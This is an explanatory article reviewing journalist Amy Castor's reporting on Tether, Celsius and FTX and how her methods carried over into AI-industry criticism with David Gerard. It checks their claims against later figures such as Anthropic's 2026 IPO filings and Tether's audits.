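# Amy Castor's crypto reporting and the AI criticism of Pivot to AI

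## Who is Amy Castor, and what did her crypto reporting find?

Amy Castor is a retired journalist who wrote about cryptocurrency, mostly as a critic. She says on her homepage that her stories ran in outlets including Foreign Policy, Al Jazeera, Artnet News, MIT Technology Review, Business Insider and Forbes, and in trade publications such as CoinDesk, Decrypt, The Block and Bitcoin Magazine. She left a staff job at Modern Consensus, another trade publication, in February 2020, and after that much of her work appeared on her own blog. In July 2021, 86 patrons supported her work with a total of $866 a month.

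Before the 2022 crash, Castor drew attention for her reporting on QuadrigaCX, a failed Canadian crypto exchange, and on the anonymous buyer who paid $69 million for a digital artwork by Beeple in 2021. She kept a running timeline of QuadrigaCX and identified the buyer as the former operator of another exchange.

Castor's regular co-writer was David Gerard, who wrote the book *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*. They recorded a podcast about the stablecoin company Tether in 2021, and by 2023 they were publishing posts under both their names. A few of the 2023 posts were titled Pivot to AI, and in June 2024 they launched a site of that name about the failures of the AI industry. The idea was "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", a reference to the site where Molly White records crypto's disasters. Castor's last listed post, from August 2024, is part of a series on Northern Data, an AI computing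 company that Tether financed. A notice on her homepage now begins "I'm retired!" and directs readers to Gerard, who runs Pivot to AI without her.

### Stablecoins, reserves and attestations

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. A customer sends the issuer a dollar, and the issuer creates a token. Traders can then use the token in place of a dollar on exchanges, which is useful for exchanges that banks will not serve. When a customer returns the token, the issuer pays out a dollar and destroys the token. Until then, the issuer holds assets, called reserves, to back its tokens and keeps the income from them.

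Tether (USDT) is the largest stablecoin, and its issuer has the same owners as the exchange Bitfinex. Most crypto trading is against tethers rather than dollars (Gerard, 2021, *Tether publishes … two pie charts of its reserves*), so a hole in Tether's reserves would be a problem for the whole market.

For years the only outside check on those reserves was the attestation, an accountant's statement about figures on a given date. An attestation is narrower than an audit and easy to exploit. Castor (2021), in *NYAG/Tether, Bitfinex settlement reveals commingling of funds*, described an example from the New York Attorney General's findings. By mid-September 2017, 442 million tethers were in circulation, and Tether had gone for months without a bank account of its own. About $61 million of its money was in a trust account that its general counsel held at the Bank of Montreal, and any other money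 was mixed with Bitfinex's. On the morning of 15 September, Tether opened an account and Bitfinex moved $382 million into it. An accounting firm checked the balance that evening and found that the tethers were backed.

### Tether and Bitfinex

Castor claimed that Tether had told the public its tokens were fully backed by dollars when they were not. The best evidence came from the search for $850 million in missing funds. Bitfinex had trouble keeping bank accounts, so it gave customers' money to Crypto Capital, a payment firm incorporated in Panama, without a written contract. In 2018 Polish authorities froze an account holding $340 million, Crypto Capital reported another $150 million frozen in Portugal, and about $350 million more sat in accounts linked to an Arizona businessman, Reggie Fowler. Bitfinex could no longer pay all its customers. It told them that rumours of insolvency were false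 and borrowed what Castor put at around $750 million from Tether's reserves.

The New York Attorney General made the investigation public in April 2019 and settled it in February 2021. The two companies paid $18.5 million, left the state and agreed to publish what Tether's reserves consisted of every quarter for two years, without admitting wrongdoing. Tether said the loan was meant to keep Bitfinex's customers served and that it agreed to the payment to put the matter behind it. Later in 2021, the US commodity regulator imposed a $41 million penalty over false statements. Garcia (2026) recalled that penalty in *Tether announces it has brought on a Big Four firm*, when Tether finally hired a major auditor.

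Investigators made these findings, and Castor explained them quickly and kept reporting on Fowler when few others did. She covered his abandoned plea deal, his unpaid lawyers and his football league, and people who knew him began to contact her. In *Reggie Fowler, Bitfinex/Tether money mule, sentenced to 6 years in prison*, Castor and Gerard (2023) describe how the scheme worked. Fowler told banks his accounts were for real estate, took in over $740 million in 2018, mostly from Bitfinex's customers, and skimmed from the deposits through what he and his partners called the "10% Fund". In June 2023 a federal judge sentenced him to six years and three months, and ordered him to forfeit $740 million and repay $53 million to the league he had defrauded.

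### Celsius

Celsius Network took crypto deposits and paid interest on them. Its founder, Alex Mashinsky, told customers it was "safer than a bank". Molly White found in victims' statements to the court that some customers believed federal deposit insurance covered their money. Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy the next month.

The first post on Castor's list with Celsius in its title dates from the month of the freeze, so she was not early to the story. She then attended hearings, and between August and December 2022 her blog carried notes on at least six of them, covering dry matters such as which customers legally owned their stablecoins and whether executives should get retention bonuses. In a heading that September, she wrote of the whole sector that "the liabilities are real, the assets are fake".

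The line is a claim about balance sheets. A crypto lender owes its customers coins that have a market price and that they can ask for back at any time. The assets it holds against that debt may be loans to failed firms, or tokens that nobody would buy in quantity. *New York vs DCG/Genesis and Gemini* (Castor and Gerard, 2023) gives the clearest example, taken from another lawsuit. The lender Genesis lost about $1.1 billion when two borrowers collapsed. Its parent company, DCG, filled the gap with an unsecured promissory note for $1.1 billion, at 1% interest, with no payments due for ten years. Genesis had charged one of the failed borrowers 8% to 15%. Discounted at 8%, the note was worth about half its face value even if DCG was certain to pay, and Genesis could not use any of it to meet withdrawals that week.

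Later events supported Castor's reporting on Celsius. In January 2023, the court-appointed examiner concluded in her final report that the company had run a very different business from the one it advertised and had used customers' money to prop up the price of its own token. The title of Castor's post on the report included the words "lies, incompetence and Ponzi schemes." Police arrested Mashinsky that July. He later pleaded guilty to fraud, and in May 2025 a judge sentenced him to twelve years in prison.

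### FTX

FTX was one of the largest crypto exchanges when it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had passed their deposits to his trading firm, Alameda. Ian Allison of CoinDesk set off the collapse by showing that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had issued. Castor again worked from documents when she covered the story.

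The first document was the declaration of John Jay Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier wound up the energy company Enron. He told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls, and Castor titled her post "FTX is worse than Enron". In his interim report of April 2023, he said that three people with no experience of managing risk had run the company and kept nearly all its crypto in wallets connected to the internet. Bankman-Fried had joked in writing that "we sometimes find $50m of assets lying around".

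Several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. The plan FTX filed in December 2023 valued customers' claims at prices on the day of the bankruptcy, when, as Castor and Gerard noted, bitcoin was at $17,000, less than half its price by the time of the plan. The version the court approved in October 2024 kept those prices and promised holders of smaller claims about 119% of their claims' value, helped by the sale of FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX would therefore receive about $20,000, which was more than the bitcoin was worth on the day of the bankruptcy but well below the price of one by the time the court approved the plan.

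### How she worked

Castor used the same method in all three cases. She started from court filings and regulators' findings, linked to them, and often told readers to read them. She arranged events by date and followed the middlemen, reasoning that a company that cannot get a bank account must be using someone else's. That is why Fowler, Crypto Capital and the Bahamian bank Deltec take up so much of her Tether coverage.

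*Tether, FTX, and Deltec Bank* (Castor and Gerard, 2024) covered a class action against the firms that had served FTX. Castor and Gerard worked through a 158-page complaint drawn from 7,000 pages of text messages, and cited the paragraph numbers for the part about Deltec. According to the plaintiffs, a Deltec executive moved FTX customers' deposits to Alameda and offered to fill in invoices for transfers he could not explain. Castor and Gerard quoted his messages ("MONEY PARTY THE BEST PARTY") and dwelt on a sham electronics shop that FTX had set up to obtain bank accounts, where a phone normally priced at $410 was on sale for $899. They joke throughout their work, but the prices they joked about here were also evidence that the shop was not selling phones.

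Castor and Gerard also doubted one claim in the plaintiffs' complaint, that Alameda had created tethers to sell them for slightly more than a dollar. They thought no market between tethers and dollars was big enough for this.

Castor's method was limited because filings record only what somebody has already investigated. Where they ran out, she guessed, in the same tone she used for documented findings. In 2021 she suspected that much of Tether's reserve consisted of IOUs from favoured customers such as FTX. The 2024 complaint partly supports this. According to the complaint, Alameda created more than $40 billion of tethers and had three days' grace to pay for them, but the payment came from FTX customers' deposits. If that is right, Tether received real dollars for those tokens, though the dollars were not Alameda's to spend. Another weakness is that most of Castor's outside experts were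 fellow sceptics.

### "Now 3% backed"

Tether published its first reserve breakdown, two pie charts, on 13 May 2021. Castor went through them slice by slice that day and soon afterwards used the headline "Tether—now 3% backed" in a newsletter.

The first chart put 75.85% of reserves in "cash and cash equivalents", and the second divided up that slice. An asset's share of total reserves is therefore its share of the slice multiplied by 75.85%. Cash, for example, made up 3.87% of the slice, or 2.9% of the total. (Castor (2021), in *Tether’s first breakdown of reserves consists of two silly pie charts*, gave fiduciary deposits as 25.2% of the slice, but her five figures add up to 101%, so she must have meant 24.2%.) The last column assumes that reserves equalled the 41.7 billion tethers then in circulation.

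| Asset, 31 March 2021 | Share of the "cash" slice | Share of all reserves | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper (short-term company debt) | 65.4% | 49.6% | $20.7bn |
| Fiduciary deposits (bank deposits placed through an agent) | 24.2% | 18.4% | $7.7bn |
| Cash | 3.9% | 2.9% | $1.2bn |
| "Reverse repo notes" | 3.6% | 2.7% | $1.1bn |
| US Treasury bills | 2.9% | 2.2% | $0.9bn |
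| Secured loans | – | 12.6% | $5.2bn |
| Bonds, funds, precious metals | – | 10.0% | $4.2bn |
| Other, including bitcoin | – | 1.6% | $0.7bn |

The headline is wrong because it presents the share of reserves held as cash as the share backed by anything. It could be true only if every other asset, including Treasury bills, were worth nothing. Castor herself had written that Treasury bills are as good as cash, and counting them raises the figure to 5.2%. Adding the fiduciary deposits raises it to 23.5%. The sentence under the headline, that less than 3% of the reserves consisted of cash, was correct.

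Tether's supporters made the opposite mistake. Coppola Comment's *Tether’s smoke and mirrors* (2021) quotes them celebrating reserves that were "76%" cash or equivalent, and points out that Tether used "reserves" to mean all its assets. Half of those assets were commercial paper from borrowers it would not name. FXStreet's *Tether’s first reserve breakdown shows token 49% backed by unspecified commercial paper* (2021) added that the charts did not mention any review by an accountant. This was the better argument, and Castor made it too. Tether had little surplus at the time, so a 10% loss on the commercial paper would have left about 95 cents behind each token, far more than three cents but still low enough to cause a run.

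No such loss came to light. By September 2022 Tether had cut its commercial paper to almost nothing and held 58% of its reserves in Treasuries, according to Blockworks' *What Backs Tether?*

### The forecasts

Castor's predictions were less accurate than her reporting. In February 2021, days after the New York settlement, she wrote that "the end is nigh for Tether" and doubted that bitcoin would reach $57,000 again. It passed $63,000 within two months. In January 2022 she predicted that pressure from regulators would eventually force stablecoin companies out of business. She and Gerard expected a 2023 draft law to shut Tether out of the United States. In May 2024, they wrote in *Tether and sanctions* that Tether's "day of reckoning" was on the horizon because sanctioned groups were using it.

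Some of her predictions came true. She expected the commodity regulator to follow New York, and it did. On 5 May 2022, with bitcoin at $36,300, she wrote that conditions were ripe for a collapse, though she did not think the big crash had begun. The stablecoin Terra failed that month, and by November bitcoin's price had fallen by more than half. But she usually said a crash was a question of when, not if, which can't be proven wrong because it gives no date. Reviewing her record in January 2022, she joked that all her predictions had been "100% correct" and that the crash was just taking longer than expected.

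Kalzumeus' *Tether required recapitalization* (2022) shared Castor's doubts about Tether, making a separate case that its reserves had fallen short. Late in 2023, she and Gerard reasonably asked why, if demand for stablecoins was real, Tether was growing while its rival USDC shrank from 44 billion to 24.4 billion. They answered that Tether was lending new tokens to big customers and counting the loans as assets. DSHR's Blog's *Good news for Tether* (2024) took up their question.

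Tether has grown since. On 30 September 2026 it had $191.45 billion of assets against $183.5 billion of liabilities, nearly all of them tokens, according to its latest attestation, as reported in InternetUA's *Tether отримала $1,5 млрд прибутку за ІІІ квартал* (2026). The surplus was $7.95 billion, and operating profit for the first nine months of the year was about $4.5 billion. Treasuries, held directly or indirectly, made up 69% of the assets, against 2% in March 2021. Secured loans were $14.2 billion, or 7% of assets, according to 蕃新聞's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), so loans to customers can now explain only a small part of the token supply. The remaining weak spot is the $27.5 billion in gold and bitcoin, because a 29% fall in both would use up the surplus.

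KPMG confirmed in August 2026 that it had completed Tether's first full audit and given an unqualified opinion on the 2025 accounts, meaning that it found them fairly presented, according to *Tether completes first full independent audit from KPMG* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Tether has the gold*, wrote that this should put the doubts about backing to rest. It mostly does for the present, but it cannot show what backed tethers in 2017 or 2021. Outsiders also have to take the details on trust, because Tether has published neither the statements nor the opinion. The Defiant's *Tether Clears First Full Audit From KPMG Without Publishing the Statements* adds that KPMG did not work to the standard that American law sets for licensed stablecoin issuers.

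That law, the GENIUS Act of 2025, is the clearest evidence against the forecast that regulators would kill stablecoins. It creates a federal licensing system for stablecoin issuers, which starts on 18 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026). White pointed to a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Tether's money went to Bo Hines's consulting firm while he worked on the law at the White House. Tether later hired him to run its American business.

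Tether's access to the big markets is less secure. New European rules have led the exchange Coinbase to convert its European customers' tethers into USDC. In autumn 2026 the US Treasury was still consulting on who may sell stablecoins in the country. EconoTimes' *Blockchain Association Seeks Narrower U.S. Stablecoin Rule* (2026) describes the industry's campaign for lighter checks on foreign issuers. Tether, now based in El Salvador, is the largest of these issuers.

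## Which habits of the crypto reporting recur in the AI criticism?

Castor and Gerard published their first article on AI, *Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI*, on 3 June 2023, when crypto news was slow. They followed it on 12 September with *Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain*. Both articles read much like their crypto posts. The pair doubt what companies say about their products, trace where the money goes, complain about regulation and ask who gets hurt.

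The AI criticism rests on thinner evidence than Castor's crypto reporting, which drew on court filings and regulators' findings. In 2023 the leading AI companies were private and published no accounts, so the two posts rely mostly on newspaper and magazine stories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and readers can now check some of Castor and Gerard's arguments against its figures.

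### Doubt about company claims

In the September post, Castor and Gerard wrote "Always put functionality first", meaning that people should find out whether an AI system works before arguing about its ethics. They took the rule from a 2022 paper, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which describes AI systems as often "constructed haphazardly, deployed indiscriminately, and promoted deceptively". Castor had asked much the same about Tether when she questioned whether the company had what it said it had.

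The rule works best on Kaedim, a startup that claimed to turn two-dimensional sketches into 3-D models with machine learning. Castor and Gerard, relying on reporting by 404 Media, wrote that human modellers did all the work, for $1 to $4 per 15-minute job. Of the cases in the two posts, this one most resembles the Tether story, because the company made a specific claim about what was behind its product and reporters found something different. In April 2024 Gerard wrote alone about a more clear-cut case, Vortax, an AI company that did not exist, and compared it to crypto's old coin offerings.

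Facebook M, a virtual assistant, fits less well because the humans behind it weren't much of a secret. Facebook had said at the launch that people trained and supervised it. M passed hard questions to people, who ended up answering over 70% of everything users asked, which showed that the software could not do most of the job.

The rule fits data annotators least well. Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pays workers in countries such as Kenya to label data and rate chatbots' answers. Castor and Gerard put these workers under the same heading as Kaedim's and suggested that companies could save on costly hardware by getting workers in poor countries "to fake it". But annotators do their work before a customer asks anything, and the trained model then answers without them. Their low pay is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the product is fake. Castor and Gerard made a better point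 in the same passage when they cited a Kenyan annotator who told New York magazine that he used ChatGPT to get through his tasks quickly. If many annotators do that, AI companies are getting chatbot output when they pay for human judgement.

They also acknowledged that one product, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, can be useful. In June they wrote that its code frequently works, but they also listed a lawsuit over copied code and research on security holes in the code it suggests. In September they asked GitHub, which told them it encouraged its own staff to use Copilot, and they said they knew other coders who found it far less work than writing boilerplate by hand. They were fair to print this, but by their own standard the word of the vendor and some acquaintances is weak evidence. They told readers to "test and measure", but neither post contains a test of their own.

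A deeper difference is that an accountant can count a crypto company's reserves on a given date, while whether an AI product works depends on the task and the version, and the answer goes out of date. In September 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote that users did not want AI products. They cited a 10% fall in visits to ChatGPT's website that June and Bing's user numbers, which barely changed after Microsoft added a chatbot.

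That judgement now looks wrong. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the third quarter's revenue came from customers paying for what they used, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Sales don't prove that a product works, since companies buy plenty of software they later regret. But existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and the work is all that a business paying by usage gets for its money, whereas someone who buys a crypto token can hope to sell it for more even if nobody ever uses it.

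### Money flows and the exit

Castor and Gerard noted that venture capitalists put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2023, while venture funding overall fell by half. The US Department of Defense, which had paid for most earlier AI booms, asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget.

Castor and Gerard then explained why venture funds might back companies that did nothing useful. A fund needs an exit, the sale or listing that turns its stake into cash, and one big win pays for many failures. A startup therefore only has to look good until somebody buys it. In crypto, funds could sell their tokens to retail investors through exchanges such as Coinbase. In AI, Castor and Gerard saw no obvious exit "beyond finding a greater fool", meaning a buyer who overpays.

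They were mostly talking about startups "whose business model is sending queries to OpenAI", and Anthropic's accounts provide little evidence about those. But the accounts can be used to test the broader suggestion that the boom offered investors no exit except hype.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, giving its early investors an exit. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company sold shares at $83 and they opened on Nasdaq at $111.50. Including a private placement, it raised $107.3 billion, the largest listing on record. Early investors have sold little so far. Vonk (2026) reported in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering. Existing holders sold the rest, worth about $2 billion at the offer price. Most institutional holders have to wait 180 days,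 until the middle of May 2027, to sell.

Whether the buyers are greater fools depends on the business they bought into. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
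| Operating result | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Its operating loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge, though the figure resembles losses from the crypto crash. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and they became a larger liability on its books as the company's value rose.

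The weak spot is Anthropic's spending commitments. By the end of September they totaled $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Randall, using a later version of the filing, puts the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months. Four more quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing just to cover those bills from sales, before paying salaries. It can bridge a gap for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit before it listed.

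Castor's line about crypto lenders, that the liabilities are real and the assets are fake, doesn't fit Anthropic. Anthropic has paying customers, and its commitments are payments for computing that fall due over many years, whereas Celsius owed its depositors coins they could demand at any time. If Anthropic fails, it will more likely be because it ordered capacity for customers who never came. Anthropic is also the most favorable AI company to test the line on. OpenAI's quarterly sales growth had slowed to 18% by August while its losses grew, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

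Castor's habit of following money from one firm to the next suits AI better than her line about fake assets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, the buyers in Anthropic's private placement included Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all sell chips or computing to AI companies. A supplier's investment can come back to it as sales, which makes demand look stronger than it would with outside customers alone.

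FTX and Alameda also passed money in a circle, but they hid it, whereas Anthropic named its investors publicly. The Bank worries that these links make stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another, but it doesn't allege fraud. It adds that AI investment has supported global growth and that the British system has held up.

### The Center for AI Safety's funders

In the June post, Castor and Gerard traced the funding of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just published a one-sentence statement saying the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promoted the statement. Castor and Gerard wrote that the center got about 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made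 his fortune from Facebook and from his software company Asana, which, they added, Altman had largely funded. They concluded that a small group of tech funders wanted the public to worry about science fiction and overlook the harm their AI businesses were doing.

The link to Altman is the weakest. He led one of Asana's several funding rounds, for $50 million in 2016, but Moskovitz had already been a billionaire for years because of Facebook. Investing in someone's company also doesn't give the investor control of that person's charity. Castor and Gerard could have cited a more direct link, since Open Philanthropy's own list of grants includes $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

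If every link were solid, the chain would show who might gain from the statement and who could pressure the people who wrote it. That would be a good reason to examine the statement harder and to distrust any claim that its sponsor is independent, but it wouldn't show that the statement is false. The Bitfinex dispute was about where the money had gone, so tracing the money settled it. Whether advanced AI could cause extinction depends on what the technology can do, regardless of who funds the people asking. The chain also can't explain why people who got no money from the center signed.

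When Castor and Gerard wrote about crypto, they kept a critic's backers and motives separate from whether the critic was right. In June 2024 a conservative nonprofit called Consumers' Research was running a loud advertising campaign against Tether. *Crypto is going* reported that the group's donors were hidden and its motives unclear, then said it was "not wrong about Tether, though".

A later event counts against their reading of the center. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center signed a public statement against the company, which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), other signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. If the center existed to protect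 its funders' AI businesses, signing the statement just before a record listing was an odd thing to do. This isn't conclusive, because an attack on one AI company can help the others, and the center's funding may have changed since 2023.

### Regulation

On crypto, Castor and Gerard mostly wanted officials to enforce existing laws. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, had sent letters asking banks to stop dealing in crypto. When Coinbase sued over the letters, Castor and Gerard commented, "well done, FDIC". In the same post, they suggested that the US sanctions office look into Tether.

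That demand carries over to some AI disputes, such as the copyright suit against GitHub. It doesn't help much in deciding who should check a powerful model before release, because in 2023 no federal law covered that. The argument was about new laws, which AI companies were offering to help write.

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license large AI providers. Castor and Gerard called this a "regulatory moat". A licence costs a rich company little and can keep a newcomer out. They pointed out that Altman was also threatening to pull OpenAI out of Europe around that time if the EU regulated it in a way he disliked. In their view, the European rules dealt with things AI companies were really doing, while Altman wanted rules for dangers he had made up.

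The suspicion was reasonable, and the threat to leave Europe is good evidence for it. But Altman told the same hearing that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects. A rule can also favour the companies already in a market and still be worth having. Few people think banks should operate without licences. As with the funding chain, Altman's motive doesn't determine whether licensing is a good idea.

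Europe has since shown that a government can regulate large AI companies without building the moat Castor and Gerard described, because providers there don't need a licence before they launch. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, published by The Next Web in August 2026, describes the powers the European Commission gained on 2 August. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the European market would hurt a fast-growing company far more than a fine, which may not deter it because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover. On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the maximum would be about $138 million, less than 1% of what the company took in during the third quarter of 2026.

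In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

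The leak supports Castor and Gerard's general suspicion that AI companies would try to write their own rules, but not the idea that those rules would be a moat against competitors. Light federal rules in place of stricter state ones would help Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic. This looks more like ordinary lobbying against regulation, which they knew well from crypto.

### Victims

The victims in Castor's crypto stories had put money in, most of them as depositors or small investors, and a bankruptcy court could list what each was owed. The 2023 posts are about striking film and television writers who feared that studios would have a chatbot draft bad scripts and pay them less to fix them, and artists who objected that companies had used their pictures without payment. They also cover students in Texas who got zeros because their professor had asked ChatGPT whether it wrote their essays,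 and it replied that it might have. The university later reversed the grades.

The worst case is the National Eating Disorders Association, whose executives replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot four days after the workers unionised. The bot gave harmful advice, and one user said everything it suggested had helped cause their eating disorder in the first place. The association backed down. The victims were the workers and the people who turned to the service for help, none of whom had invested any money.

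The main reason for the shift is that hardly anyone among the public could buy a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023. If the startups failed, venture funds would take the loss. AI instead harmed people who used it or whose employers used it on them. Small investors come up only in a minor part of the September post, where Castor and Gerard discuss crypto miners that were moving their GPUs to AI. They compare one miner, Hive Blockchain, which had renamed itself Hive Digital Technologies, to Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company whose shares rose 394% when it became Long Blockchain in 2017. Northern Data, which they would investigate in 2024, is in the same part of the market.

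The shift from crypto to AI made their work harder. A Celsius customer's loss is recorded on a claim form, but a writer's loss depends on what a studio would have paid without the chatbot, which nobody knows. The helpline clearly did harm, but the blame falls partly on the software and partly on the executives who removed the human staff, and tracing payments would not reveal that.

Since then the public has acquired a stake. Randall reports that Anthropic planned to reserve 15% to 20% of its IPO shares for individual buyers, compared with the usual 5% to 10%. At the offer price, 20% is worth about $16 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, quotes an analyst at the data firm PitchBook who called retail money "less sensitive to price". Castor and Gerard had this sort of buyer in mind. Others will own the shares without choosing to, because index funds in American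 retirement plans are likely to buy them, as Revell (2026) explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*.

Morningstar's analysts valued the shares at $92, with $25 as their bad case and $188 as their good one. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 would lose 78% in the bad case. The research firm New Constructs thought the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion, though the market briefly valued it at over $2 trillion.

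Blakeley (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us*, much as Castor and Gerard do, that the founders and bankers are sure of a payday while everyone else carries the risk. She is right about the bankers, but the co-founders' payday is less certain because they face a 365-day lock-up. Even so, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reportedly going to sell around $250 million of shares.

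Bonds expose the public less directly. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Pension funds and insurers hold a lot of such debt for ordinary savers. But the cloud companies earn a lot outside AI, so a bad bet on data centres would probably cut their profits long before it stopped them from repaying their debt.

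Mashinsky told Celsius's depositors that their money was safer than in a bank. People who lose money on a risky share aren't victims in the same way. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares could read about the operating loss and the spending commitments in the prospectus. Savers in index funds are in a more awkward position, because although nobody lied to them, their funds can buy the shares without asking them.

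## What happened when they investigated an AI company financed by Tether?

Castor and Gerard looked most closely at an AI business in a three-part series on Northern Data, which they published in July and August 2024. Northern Data is a German company that rents out GPUs for AI work. Because Tether was its majority owner, they could investigate it as they had investigated crypto, by reading announcements, accounts and a lawsuit and asking where the money came from. They suspected that Northern Data was nearly broke, that Tether might not have paid for its chips, and that both companies hoped to get rich from an overpriced stock-market listing.

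### From pharmaceuticals to AI

Northern Data began as Biosilu Healthcare, a pharmaceutical broker for Asian markets. As the 2017 bitcoin bubble deflated, it became Northern Bitcoin, a miner with machines in Norway, and its shares started trading in Munich in May 2018. It took its present name after buying an American miner, Whinstone US, in 2019. Aroosh Thillainathan became chief executive in January 2020 and promoted the company as a provider of high-performance computing. Castor and Gerard pointed out in Part I that the company's filings showed almost all its revenue still came from crypto mining.

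A young bitcoin enthusiast had started Whinstone US in 2018 with a $5,000 loan from his father. Northern Bitcoin bought the company with new shares worth 119 million euros, or about $130 million, nearly 400 times Whinstone's 2019 revenue of $328,922. Castor and Gerard hinted that this might have been a way of "printing free money" for Whinstone's backers. But they also reported that Northern Data sold the Whinstone business to another miner, Riot, in 2021 for $651 million in cash and Riot shares. That was five times the purchase price, so Northern Data did not obviously overpay, even though rising crypto prices probably explain part of the gain and Riot later sued over $84 million of liabilities that it said Northern Data had not disclosed. Northern Data lost that case and was appealing when the post came out.

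The forecast for 2020 is better evidence against the company. Northern Data told investors to expect revenue of 120 million to 140 million euros and an operating profit of at least 45 million. Its revenue was 16.4 million euros, less than a seventh of the low end of its forecast, and it made an operating loss of 12.3 million. BaFin, the German financial regulator, filed a criminal complaint in October 2021.

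Northern Data kept issuing new shares to buy companies, and the number outstanding rose from 14.6 million to 53.5 million between 2020 and 2023. An investor who owned 10% at the start and bought no more would have ended with 2.7%. This dilution does no harm if the companies bought are worth as much as the shares issued for them. But Northern Data paid the 765 million euro price of two firms, Decentric and Bitfield, entirely in its own shares, whose value depended on investors believing the forecasts.

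Northern Data earned most of its crypto revenue from mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using miners, which left the company with many GPUs and nothing profitable to mine. To sell AI computing it needed newer chips, and it could not pay Nvidia for them with its own shares.

### How Tether supplied the chips

The chip deal went through Damoon, an Irish company that Tether set up in June 2023 and funded with "the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs", valued at 400 million euros. A few weeks later, Northern Data agreed to buy Damoon with new shares of the same value, and Damoon was to acquire the chips before the sale closed. That September, CoinDesk's *Stablecoin Issuer Tether Ventures Into AI With Northern Data* reported, based on a Northern Data press release, that Damoon had bought them. Tether said the investment did not affect its reserves.

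The sale closed in January 2024 and left Tether with 51% of Northern Data. Tether had also given the company an unsecured credit line of 575 million euros, running to 2030. In *Tether and Northern Data. Part II*, Castor and Gerard put Tether's total exposure at 1.1 billion euros.

They distrusted the word "equivalent" and wondered how a company that most banks avoid could have paid Nvidia. They offered what they called a "pure hypothetical". In it, Damoon orders the chips without paying. Before Nvidia delivers, Tether sells Damoon to Northern Data, which takes on the order and the bill. Tether ends up with 400 million euros of shares in a listed company without having paid Nvidia anything. They said they could find no outside evidence that the chips had arrived, but that such evidence might exist.

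Under this scheme, Nvidia would still want its money on delivery, and Northern Data did not have 400 million euros. The scheme could change who paid and when, but someone still had to pay for the chips. Northern Data now runs about 22,000 GPUs, so the doubt about whether the chips existed was wrong, but it is still unclear which bank account Tether used.

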